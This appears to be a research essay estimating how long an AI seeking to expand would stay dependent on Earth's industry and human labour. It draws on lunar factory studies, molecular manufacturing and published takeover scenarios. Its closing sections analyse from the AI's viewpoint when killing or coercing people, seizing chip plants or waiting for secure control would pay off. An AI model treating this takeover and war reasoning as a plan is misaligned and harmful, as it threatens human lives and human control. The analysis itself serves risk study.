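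The team assumed that a factory would take one working year to copy itself. Their growth table treats this as two calendar years, presumably because solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night. The number of factories would therefore double every two years, about half as fast as Forethought and Binder expect automated industry to double on Earth. After 20 calendar years, including the time to set up the seed, there would be 512 factories. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, so that it could start contributing sooner, there would be more than 12,000.

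The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a more optimistic plan, made by another group at a workshop that year, for a 37-tonne lunar installation. Its machine shop would build another process plant, machine shop and mass driver (an electric catapult for launching cargo) in 90 days, about eight times as fast as the NASA design. Because two plans from the same year differ so much, neither copying time is very reliable.

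NASA never funded the next stage. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981.

### The last few per cent

Metzger says the 1980 factory had 80% closure. The team's own chapter gives no single figure, but cites earlier studies in which space factories that did not copy themselves could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. The team called the remainder "vitamin parts", because a factory would need them in small amounts and couldn't make them itself. Their examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

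One reason for the remainder is chemical. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = share of the element in the machine / (share in the soil × extraction efficiency)

Iron makes up about 13% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If extraction is 93% efficient, a machine that is half iron requires about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply its iron. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is 1% copper requires nearly 750 kilograms per kilogram of machine. Since the same soil can yield every element in turn, the element that requires the most soil determines the total.

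| Materials the machines use | Number of elements | Soil for full closure (kg per kg of product) |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the NASA factory design | 18 | 45 |
| Those people use on average, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 |
| Those in American industry | 84 | 2,984 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that a factory might do better to import the last 5 to 10%. A factory that had to be fully independent should use only a few, common elements. An AI designing such a factory would wire it with aluminium and avoid copper almost everywhere.

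But these figures cover only elements, and making a chip takes more than the right elements. Every part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. The list of required parts ends only if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part to it. Earth's industry shows that a finite set of machines can be enough, because its machines, with human help, make all its other machines. The NASA team acknowledged that nobody knew how small the set could be.

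Chips are the worst case because the equipment is so much larger than the product. One of ASML's EUV machines weighs around 150 tonnes, more than the whole NASA seed, and a chip plant needs hundreds of other tools. Bearings need less equipment, but the machines must grind hard steel to within a fraction of a micrometre, and they need precision bearings themselves.

Some imports never become part of a machine. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns against leaving out high-purity reagents, process gases, electrodes and the standards that laboratories use to check their measurements. The NASA factory would dissolve minerals in hydrofluoric acid, and the soil contains so little fluorine that replacing one lost kilogram would take about six tonnes of soil. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) therefore proposes a lunar industry that recycles all its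 reagents, uses simple machines in preference to sophisticated ones, and gets what the Moon lacks from asteroids.

### Growing the factory on the Moon

Industry in space might be able to start without a complete factory sent from Earth. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes sending a small set of machines that can't copy itself and using it to build a more complete industry in stages. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, two small chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people steer from Earth.

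These machines build a second generation that is worse than the first, with alloys so poor that the parts have to be 2.5 times as heavy. From there the equipment improves, roughly as industry on Earth did from the 1700s onwards, except that the engineers already know which technologies to develop.

| Generation | What it can do | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make gases, water, crude metal, ceramics and solar cells | Complete machines |
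| 2 | Make the same, then plastics and rubber | Finished electronics boxes |
| 3 | Build larger chemical plants and simple circuit boards | Chips |
| 4 | Build chip-printing machines | Chips, including those for the printing machines |
| 5 | Make its own chips and robots | About 1% of the total |
| 6 | Make everything | None |

Metzger and colleagues used a spreadsheet to track mass, energy and production times as the industry grew over about 20 years, with a new generation every two years in the main cases. At full speed, the industry needs 41 tonnes landed from Earth and ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. (Metzger later gave the equipment total as 100,000 tonnes, perhaps confusing it with the number of robots.) At half speed, it needs only 12 tonnes from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The slower version needs fewer imports because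 it stays small until it can make its own electronics.

The time a generation needs to build the next one depends mostly on how fast the printers work compared with how much the machines weigh:

time = mass of the next generation / (printing rate × share of the time with power)

The first generation's eight printers each produce half a kilogram an hour. At a good site near a pole, with sunlight 70% of the time, they would make about 24.5 tonnes a year. A copy of the 7.7-tonne set in crude metal would weigh about 19 tonnes, so printing it would take around nine months. But printers on sale when Metzger and colleagues wrote produced only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that rate a generation might take ten years. The researchers expected to make up the difference by printing moulds and casting parts in them, which is plausible for frames and brackets but much less so for motors.

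Sunlight matters nearly as much. An industry at a site with power 40% of the time, instead of 70%, ends up less than a tenth as large. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass landed from Earth doubles to 83 tonnes, though the industry could keep that mass down by taking another six to eight years to grow.

Metzger and colleagues' case for making chips on the Moon follows from the closure formula. By the masses they list, electronics are about 5% of the first set of machines. If Earth kept supplying the electronics, closure would stay at around 95% and imports would grow as fast as the industry. In their model, even the bare chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

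Yet the model is also hardest to believe on chipmaking. In the slow case, the whole industry weighs 156 tonnes at the end, hardly more than one EUV machine. Metzger and colleagues do say that the first lunar chips would be crude, with larger transistors than Earth's, and older lithography machines are much lighter. But their spreadsheet represents chipmaking as a mass of equipment with a given output. It leaves out the chain of suppliers behind each tool, much as Binder's tables group precision gearboxes with simpler goods.

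An AI able to direct whole industries would remove some of the model's other difficulties. It would not need a workforce on Earth to steer the robots despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. Metzger later called the lack of people on the Moon to find and repair faults a serious omission, and wrote that without them the model "may prove far too simplistic". Robots that could run Earth's industry unaided could presumably repair a lunar refinery as well, once they had learned how dust and vacuum damage it.

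### A factory that keeps importing

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, accepts that the parts that are hardest to make will come from Earth for a long time. His factory would make pipes, plates, frames, bolts and glass on site and import its most complicated machinery. People on Earth would steer it on the Moon, and astronauts would run it on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid.

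Shubov has good reason to think that the simple parts could be made quickly. A 25-tonne machine that makes steel pipe can produce its own weight in pipe in two days. Because a piece of metal has to pass through several machines, he estimates that a set of machines would take 12 to 20 days to make its own weight in finished products. At that rate, industry in space could double within a year even if mining and assembly were much slower.

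The imports would still be large in total. Shubov suggests bringing thin solar cells from Earth and covering them with lunar glass, because depositing layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick may be too difficult for a young colony. Cells made in 1989 already produced 1,700 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt of them would weigh about 590 tonnes. That is most of what all the world's rockets could have landed on the Moon in a year. He thinks the total payload from Earth may be larger while the colony is growing fast than while people are setting it up.

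He is also much less confident than Metzger about full independence. He thinks designing equipment that can shape and assemble parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, and that a factory that needs no help might come only after people have settled the solar system. An AI with a million copies working in parallel could do that much design work in months, but it would have to wait for test equipment to run and break.

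For an AI with a firm hold on Earth, a guided factory is probably the sensible way to begin. Sending up chips from an existing plant would cost less than building a chip industry on the Moon, until the launches became too expensive. The AI might therefore depend on Earth for longer than it had to. An AI that feared losing its factories on Earth would have more reason to pay for full closure early.

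### Taking Mercury apart

The most ambitious growth calculation assumes these problems are already solved. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how long it would take to surround the Sun with solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which power mass drivers that throw rock and metal into space. Factories there turn the material into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so the mass drivers can launch more.

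Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. They also assume that turning this material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the final four years.

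They don't assume a doubling time, but their figures imply one. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,160 watts per square metre, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes 9 million joules. A square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kilograms and, on their figures, supplies enough energy to launch the material for another in less than three days, or for about 136 in a year. The five-year wait makes growth much slower than that. Using a = 136 and τ = 5 in the formula for construction delays on Earth, g = a × e^(−gτ), gives a growth rate of 0.99 a year and a doubling time of about eight months.

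The main objection is heat. Near the end, much of the Sun's output would reach one small planet, Mercury, and whatever didn't go into lifting rock would warm the ground. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's entire output became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No solid survives much above 4,000 kelvin. The power would reach such limits about two decades into the project, and growth would then have to stop.

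The next table applies his method to several temperatures. It assumes that half of the power lifts material and half becomes heat, which is more generous than Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption.

| Highest surface temperature | What happens there | Years to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Most machinery would already need special materials | 14,000 |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 850 |
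| 3,000 K | Much of the rock and iron boils | 170 |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known solid melts | 53 |

If only a tenth of the power lifted material and the rest heated the surface, each of these times would be nine times longer.

One of the paper's authors has since replied to critics online that removing the waste heat is far from trivial and might slow the work. But he now prefers collectors made of very light foil, which would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it. This largely answers the objection, because if the collectors were a hundredth as heavy, the AI would need only 1% of Mercury, and at 2,000 kelvin it could lift that much in about 14 years. The heat limit still allows for capturing most of the Sun's light, even though it rules out using up the planet in three decades.

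For an AI still on Earth, a more serious gap is that the calculation tracks only energy and collectors. The mass drivers, mining robots and factories have to multiply just as fast, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fully automated industry can build them. The same author has said he would like to model how many of each machine to build and when, which is the problem Binder solved for Earth with the von Neumann growth rate. So the 31 years begin only once a seed with nearly full closure is on Mercury.

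In discussing probes to other galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg consider how small a self-copying machine could be. They take 500 tonnes as an upper limit, based on a 1980 design, and 30 grams as their working figure. They argue for 30 grams by pointing out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak. An acorn shows that a tiny seed can build something large, but it grows in soil and air that already supply what it needs, and it builds only wood, leaves and more acorns. Nobody has a design for a 30-gram machine that could make a chip plant out of asteroid rock.

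### What anyone has made so far

Engineers have mostly tested the first step, getting oxygen out of soil. Metzger and colleagues describe plants that they and their partners ran in 2008 and 2010 on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea, where the ground resembles the Moon's. NASA's MOXIE instrument made about 122 grams of oxygen on Mars between 2021 and 2023, but from the air rather than from soil. No one has yet built a mine or smelter off Earth, or a self-copying factory anywhere.

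Much of the recent work is still modelling. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* cites an estimate that producing and storing a kilogram of liquid oxygen from soil with 10% ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium, would take 24.3 kilowatt-hours. A plant making 100 tonnes a year would need a steady 0.28 megawatts, about a sixth of the NASA factory's nominal power. Such a plant also has to save more mass than it uses, and making more oxygen will never achieve this if each tonne requires too much imported mass in spare parts, consumables and power supply.

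Space agencies want local materials mainly to reduce what their missions have to bring from Earth, and China's planned Chang'e 8 lander is partly meant to test uses for lunar soil. Companies' plans are much larger. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises a published roadmap for launching a gigawatt of orbital computing a year by the end of 2027 and a terawatt a year several years later. In the long run, factories on the Moon would make solar panels and radiators, and a mass driver would launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year. Even 500 terawatts a year would mean adding about 26 times the world's present energy supply annually.

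Panels and radiators are the right things to start with because they are heavy and fairly simple. In that summary of the roadmap, the lunar factories make no chips. If chips weighed only 100 grams per kilowatt, building 500 terawatts of satellites a year would take 50 million tonnes of chips, about 18,000 times the mass all the world's rockets launched in the year to June 2026.

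## How long would the dependence on Earth last?

An expanding AI's dependence on Earth would end in steps, and forecasts can differ by decades because they have different steps in mind.

A seed becomes *independent* when it can build a complete copy of itself, including chips and bearings, with nothing sent from Earth. This ends the bootstrap phase. Much later, industry in space *overtakes* Earth's when it starts using more power. Later still, Earth becomes *expendable* when the AI could lose all its machines here with hardly any setback.

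An AI with a good stockpile of imported parts might survive the loss of Earth slightly before its seed was independent. At 99% closure, each tonne of imported parts supports 100 tonnes of new machinery. A store of 1,000 tonnes would let a 100-tonne factory double ten times, to about 100,000 tonnes. The AI could use that time to finish its own chip plant.

Even an independent seed would be a poor replacement for Earth. If the AI's industry uses a power E on Earth and S in space, losing Earth sets the AI back by

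delay = doubling time × log₂(1 + E / S)

If the seed uses 1.7 megawatts, the nominal power of NASA's 1980 design, and industry on Earth is as large as today's, the delay is 23 doublings. It falls to one doubling when the two industries are equal. When the industry in space is 100 times larger, the delay is 0.014 doublings, or five days if doubling takes a year. The estimates below treat Earth as expendable from that point. The threshold is arbitrary, but one ten times higher would lengthen the dependence by only 3.3 doublings.

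### Adding up the years

The time from now until industry in space reaches a given size is roughly

years until machines need no people + further years until a seed is independent + doubling time × log₂(target power / seed power)

The middle term is the time it takes to build the rockets and factories, land the equipment and learn to make every part in space. If the AI does some of this while it still needs people, only the years after it stops needing them count toward this term.

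The next table shows three cases, all starting with 1.7 megawatts. Each case assumes that Earth's industry by then uses as much power as solar panels on all land could supply, about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed years until machines need no people | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Assumed further years until a seed is independent | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Assumed doubling time in space | 2 years | 1 year | 1 month |
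| **Years from now until:** | | | |
| A seed is independent | 70 | 17 | 4 |
| Industry in space matches today's human energy use | 117 | 40 | 6 |
| Industry in space overtakes Earth's | 133 | 49 | 6.6 |
| Earth is expendable | 147 | 55 | 7.2 |

The 50-year and ten-year figures come from Lee's and Cotra's forecasts, the 20-year figure from Metzger and colleagues' lunar model, and the two-year doubling time from NASA's factory. The one-year doubling time is Forethought and Binder's estimate for Earth, which is optimistic for the Moon. A month is at the slow end of Binder's limits for an energy system redesigned to grow as fast as possible. The other numbers are guesses.

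The dependence could last longer than in the slow case, since machines might never do without people. The cases also differ in which stage takes longer. In the middle case, 38 of the 55 years come after the seed can grow by itself, so halving the doubling time would save 19 years. In the fast case, more than half the time passes before that point, and even instant doubling would save only about three years.

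### Why a bigger seed saves little time

Sending ten times as much equipment at the start would shorten the dependence on Earth by only about 3.3 doubling times (log₂ 10).

| Seed power | Mass at the NASA design's ratio (tonnes) | Doublings to today's human energy use | Doublings to Earth's solar limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 MW | 100 | 23 | 32 |
| 17 MW | 1,000 | 20 | 28 |
| 170 MW | 10,000 | 17 | 25 |
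| 1.7 GW | 100,000 | 13 | 22 |

Waiting to launch a seed ten times larger is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than the time industry in space would take to grow tenfold. That limit is 6.6 years if the industry doubles every two years, and about three months if it doubles every month. Launching a small seed at once and sending more later would usually be better than waiting.

Earth has such a large head start that its industry would probably fill the planet before industry elsewhere caught up. If industry doubles equally fast in both places, and Earth's is as large as today's when a 1.7-megawatt seed starts work, Earth's industry would cover the land with solar panels after a little over eight doublings. By then the seed would have grown to about 540 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would need 23 more doublings to catch up.

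Industry in space would have to double almost four times as fast as industry on Earth to overtake it before the land was full. If Earth could supply 3,000 times today's energy, as Davidson and colleagues suppose, Earth's industry could double about 11.6 more times, and industry in space would have to double three times as fast. Steady sunlight might help industry in space somewhat, but early factories on the Moon would have worse materials and slower repairs than those on Earth.

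An Earth full of industry could shorten the wait by exporting far more than a seed. If it sent equipment that used 1% as much power as its own industry, industry in space would start at 60 terawatts and need about seven doublings to match Earth's. At the NASA design's ratio of mass to power, 3.5 billion tonnes of equipment would have to land on the Moon. About 260,000 rockets with Starship's planned payload could deliver it in a year if each flew daily. The propellant for that year would hold as much energy as Earth's solar panels produced in nine days, so the energy supply wouldn't prevent it.

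In the middle case, Earth might be full of industry around year 27 if filling it took the 17 years that Binder's figures imply. Industry in space could then overtake Earth's around year 35 instead of year 49. The AI would reach that point sooner by relying more heavily on Earth, so it would have a strong reason to build up Earth's industry before moving away.

### The AI 2027 schedule

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, fits most of this into a few years. An AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. During 2028, the United States and China create special economic zones where AI plans production and directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. By early 2030, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI expands around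 people for about three more months, then kills them in mid-2030. By 2035, it has launched trillions of tonnes of material into space.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues think the zones would double in about a year on their own, and that trade with everyone else makes them double faster. They also write that economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. That would cut the world economy's doubling time from 20 years, their figure for today, to about eight months.

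A doubling time of eight months is too slow for the expansion in 2029. Even starting from today's entire energy supply, industry would need eight doublings to cover an area as large as the world's land. To do that between the end of 2028 and early 2030, it would have to double in less than two months each time. The later expansion in space has to be about as fast. Growing from a 100-tonne seed to 2 trillion tonnes by 2035 would take 34 doublings, or one every seven or eight weeks. Starting with a million tonnes would allow about three months per doubling.

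The scenario, like Forethought, justifies such speeds by citing how fast living things multiply. Its most extreme example is an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The arithmetic is correct, since a single cell a micrometre across would need about 88 doublings to cover them, which would take 44 days. But algae, like Armstrong and Sandberg's acorn, find their nutrients around them and don't have to make computer chips.

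Kokotajlo is more cautious about the start. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (80,000 Hours, 2025), he says that a superintelligence would learn to control robots very quickly, but that producing enough of them would be more of a bottleneck. He imagines AI companies converting car factories and building up perhaps five times as fast as America did in the Second World War. Even so, by the end of 2028 the zones in AI 2027 are making robots of all kinds at a rate of 12 million a year. That is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière think plausible for 2030 without robots' help.

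The AI in the scenario also waits on purpose. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that humans lose any realistic chance of stopping it around the end of 2027, more than two years before it kills them. The AI has secure control well before it is self-sufficient, so it can use the time to make very sure that its own industrial base can run without people. Lifland says he and his co-authors don't feel strongly about the exact length of the wait.

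They have since moved their forecasts later, then earlier. An update in December 2025 put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

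If the whole scenario had run at 75% of its original speed since publication, the killing would move from 2030 to about 2032. If superintelligence came in 2034 and the later events took as long as they do in the scenario, the killing would come in 2036 or 2037. The group has not forecast either date. Its revisions concern what AI can do, and in making them the group assumed that only technology slows AI down. They provide little information about how fast anyone could build factories.

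### A week to build molecular factories

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary, a fictional AI named Sable needs people to maintain its infrastructure but wants to weaken their control. It engineers a virus that causes cancer, and because doctors rely on AI to design the cures, Sable can choose whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. Companies build humanoid robots to replace the dead, and survivors work alongside the robots to keep things running.

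Three years after its release, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself and become superintelligent. After about a week of experiments, it has molecular factories, which soon double perhaps once an hour. The dependent stage therefore lasts about three years, and the rest of the bootstrap phase might last only weeks.

At that speed, the size of the seed hardly matters. A diamond machine with a volume of one cubic micrometre would weigh about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. It could grow into 100 tonnes of machinery in 65 doublings, which would take less than three days, about as long as the flight to the Moon.

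In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* their best guess at what physics allows, and say that the exact technologies are hard to predict. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. Even if they are right about that, an AI could take much longer than a week to get there.

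### The case for molecular manufacturing

The idea of molecular factories comes mainly from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed *mechanosynthesis*, in which tiny tools position reactive molecules so that bonds form exactly where the designer wants them, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules are mixed and collide at random. Machines built by mechanosynthesis could build more machines.

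Algae already work as solar-powered factories a few micrometres wide, and many kinds can copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes, which build proteins, can make an enormous variety of parts from a single set of instructions. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an engineer could do much better. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, while diamond has strong bonds throughout. Evolution also works through small changes that are each useful, so it can't easily produce a machine that works only when complete. A superintelligence might begin with proteins and use them to make smaller, stronger tools.

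Yudkowsky and Soares write that Drexler's machines could double every hour, using sunlight and materials from the air. They also cite a calculation by Freitas that such machines could consume the biosphere in less than three days. They think the true minimum could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days, but "almost surely not three years". These figures leave out the time needed to invent the machines, which Yudkowsky and Soares also expect to be short. They think invention is mostly a matter of thinking and that testing need not take long.

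Energy alone doesn't rule out hourly doubling. A diamond layer one micrometre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. If making it took as much energy per kilogram as Binder's plastic solar film, and it produced as much power per square metre, it would generate the energy used to make it in about an hour. This estimate is optimistic because extracting the carbon from carbon dioxide would use at least four fifths of that energy. A thicker layer would take longer, and growth would slow sharply once the machines covered the ground and began to shade each other.

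### What the critics doubt

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley said in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world", a statement that Freitas and Merkle quote to dispute. One of the best-known objections was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which a tool that grips an atom firmly enough to move it may not be able to let go.

The physicist Richard Jones makes a more moderate criticism in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines. He finds no obvious violation of physics in *Nanosystems*, but says many vital parts remain "black boxes" with no worked-out design. At the nanoscale, surfaces stick together strongly and heat constantly shakes every part. Jones thinks Drexler's supporters seriously underestimate both problems, especially for machines that work at room temperature. He also sees a huge gap between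 existing tools and the first working machine.

So far, the critics have been closer to right. Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. The online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), by a former believer, added in July 2026 that molecular technology keeps improving but looks more like chemistry and biology than clockwork.

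In 2026, however, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Canada demonstrated some of the basic steps. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, one pair at a time. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the surface to create a reactive site. Then they brought the site towards a molecule carrying a carbon pair, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer at each attempt. When the carbon bonded to the silicon, they pulled back, which broke the carbon's bond to the molecule.

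This seems to avoid the sticky-fingers problem because the carbon is part of the tool until it bonds elsewhere, so the tool doesn't have to grip it, as Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) explains. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts. Small changes to the tool also affect the result. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 163 attempts.

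These results are strong evidence that such chemistry is possible, but they are still a long way from a machine that copies itself. Cowie and colleagues built an eight-atom pattern in four steps, each of which succeeded 84 to 97% of the time, so the whole sequence would work about 70% of the time. Their largest pattern had 18 atoms. One of Drexler's gears has about 3,500, and if each step added two atoms with 99% reliability, about one gear in 40 million would come out perfect. An AI would need far better reliability or a good way to correct mistakes. A cubic micrometre of diamond contains 176 billion atoms, and copying it in an hour would mean placing 49 million atoms a second.

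The experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, except for some by Blue and colleagues at 77 kelvin, so they don't test Jones's concern about room temperature. That concern may matter less in space, which is already a vacuum, and some craters on the Moon that never get sunlight are colder than 77 kelvin. Softer machines that resemble living cells may be easier to invent, but they need water, carbon and nitrogen, which are scarce on most of the Moon, so they might speed up industry on Earth much more than industry in space.

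How soon an AI could invent such machines depends on how many experiments it needs. Suppose it needs a million, each lasting an hour. It would finish in six weeks with 1,000 microscopes, but would take more than 11 years with ten, unless it first built more. Nobody knows whether a million is roughly right. A phase of weeks is possible only if the AI needs very few experiments or has a great deal of laboratory equipment, and it would probably depend on people to build the first of that equipment. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* puts atomic-scale manufacturing last of three stages, which is a more plausible order.

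### Which input each dispute is about

The next table shows how much each disagreement matters by changing one input of the middle case and leaving the others alone.

| Dispute | Input | When industry in space overtakes Earth's, compared with year 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Cotra | Years until machines need no people | 40 years later with Lee's median |
| AI 2027 and Cotra | Years until machines need no people | 6 or 7 years earlier with the scenario's date of mid-2030 |
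| Metzger and Shubov | Years until a seed is independent | 13 years later with Metzger's 20 years; Shubov expects longer but gives no date |
| Binder and the NASA team | Doubling time | 32 years later with NASA's two years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, and Jones | Whether the doubling time can fall to hours | 32 years earlier if it falls to an hour |

Changing only the doubling time understates the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Jones. Molecular factories could also make chips and bearings, so an AI that had them might stop needing people and reach full closure at almost the same time.

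Lifland and Yudkowsky also disagree about how long an AI would choose to wait. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, which is partly why the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's story proceeds without delay. Lifland told AXRP that the loss is too small a share of the available resources to matter much. If he is right, an AI with secure control would lose almost nothing by spending an extra decade on Earth. It would also care less about the 23 doublings it would lose if Earth were destroyed. Earth could therefore become expendable soon after the first seed was independent, provided that nobody could attack the seed.

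## When would conflict over Earth's industry endanger people most?

Conflict over Earth's industry would probably endanger people most when an AI could nearly manage without them but they could still stop it. An AI that needed millions of workers would lose too much by attacking everyone, and an AI with secure control would have no opponents left to fight. A nearly self-sufficient AI might survive a war against people, and might lose everything if it left them free to act.

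Self-sufficiency and secure control can come in either order, which gives four possible situations.

| | People or rival AIs can stop the AI | Nobody can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs people | It gains from trade, but may threaten people or seize plants | It can force people to work until robots replace them |
| The AI doesn't need people | It has the strongest reason to attack | People live only if it has a reason to spare them |

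The superintelligence in AI 2027 gains secure control more than two years before it kills people, so it never has to fight for its factories. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also considers it plausible that AIs could keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs. But if several governments and AIs stayed powerful while industry was being automated, AIs could become self-sufficient before anyone had secure control, and war would be more likely.

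### How falling dependence leads to war

War destroys things that both sides want. If they agreed on how a war would end, they could usually both do better by accepting about the same division without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon analysed war in these terms in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the idea to AIs with about as much power as people.

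Let the value of Earth's industry be 1 and the AI's chance of winning a war be p. If a war would cost the AI an amount a and cost people an amount h, both sides prefer peace as long as the AI's share lies between

p − a and p + h

The AI's dependence on people adds to a, the loss it expects from the fighting itself, as a share of what is in dispute. Suppose it has an even chance of winning, but victory would be worthless because nobody would be left to run its power plants. Then a is at least 0.5, and the AI would do no worse by accepting any settlement, even one that gave it nothing. If robots later lowered a to 0.1, it would fight rather than accept less than 40%.

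A later post on Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring this change by how far production would fall if people stopped working. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep producing alone. At "parity", losing the AIs would do more harm than losing the people, and at "supremacy", production would rise if people left. An AI whose supply chain had only reached adequacy would still lose nearly all its output in a war that killed its human workers. Most of the restraint on going to war would disappear between adequacy and supremacy.

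Smaller losses from war don't by themselves cause war, since the two sides could agree on new terms. Agreements are much harder to keep when one side is quickly getting stronger. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning this year and will have an 80% chance next year, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If they wait, the AI will accept no less than 0.7 next year, which leaves them at most 0.3. The AI might promise to ask for less, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

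People would therefore have a reason to act early, while the AI would prefer to wait. An AI that expected them to act might attack before it was ready. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar argument about countries, and finds a significant risk that one would start a war to stop another from building a superintelligence. So the first war over automated industry might be between governments.

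The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Goldstein notes that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that nobody has fought such a war before. Planned Obsolescence also predicts a period in which robots do much of the work and nobody knows how easily the remaining people could be replaced. An AI that overestimated its independence could start a war, kill a great many people, and then shut down for lack of repairs.

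Goldstein also worries that the two sides would find it hard to agree on limits to a war, because an AI may have no equivalent of human cities, civilians or territory. This matters less while the AI's industry is on Earth, since it would have power stations and factories to protect. But people use many of the same facilities. If the grid that supplied a data centre also supplied hospitals and water pumps, fighting over it could kill people whom neither side meant to harm.

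The model stops being useful once the AI is so much stronger than people that its expected losses approach zero. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills.

### How far would dependence protect people?

An AI's dependence on Earth's industry is a good reason to expect that it would not kill everyone early, but a much weaker reason to expect that most people would be safe.

An AI might need only a small part of humanity. Lee allows that the leftover jobs might take hundreds of millions of people, but even 300 million workers would be less than 4% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and families, and an AI couldn't easily tell which distant supplier mattered. It would therefore have reason to keep many more people alive than the workers themselves, but not everyone.

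An AI that needed human workers could still treat them badly. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) compares a superintelligence to the European states that negotiated among themselves to divide Africa and then extracted its labour and resources. In the Congo Free State, the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced people to collect rubber. The business depended on their labour, yet violence, hunger and disease probably killed millions.

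An AI could also use coercion to become independent. Planned Obsolescence points out that AIs might manipulate or force some people into building the infrastructure that would later replace them. An AI that still needed people might instead take over a few plants that everyone relied on, such as those that make advanced chips, and leave the rest of the economy alone.

Weaker AIs could be more violent than stronger ones. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that a weak AI may carry out threats to make people back down, or may be unable to protect itself from them without killing them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt adds that failed attempts to seize power could also kill many people, especially with many rogue AIs, if one stood to benefit. An AI that failed might have misjudged how much it needed people,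 or might not have cared about surviving.

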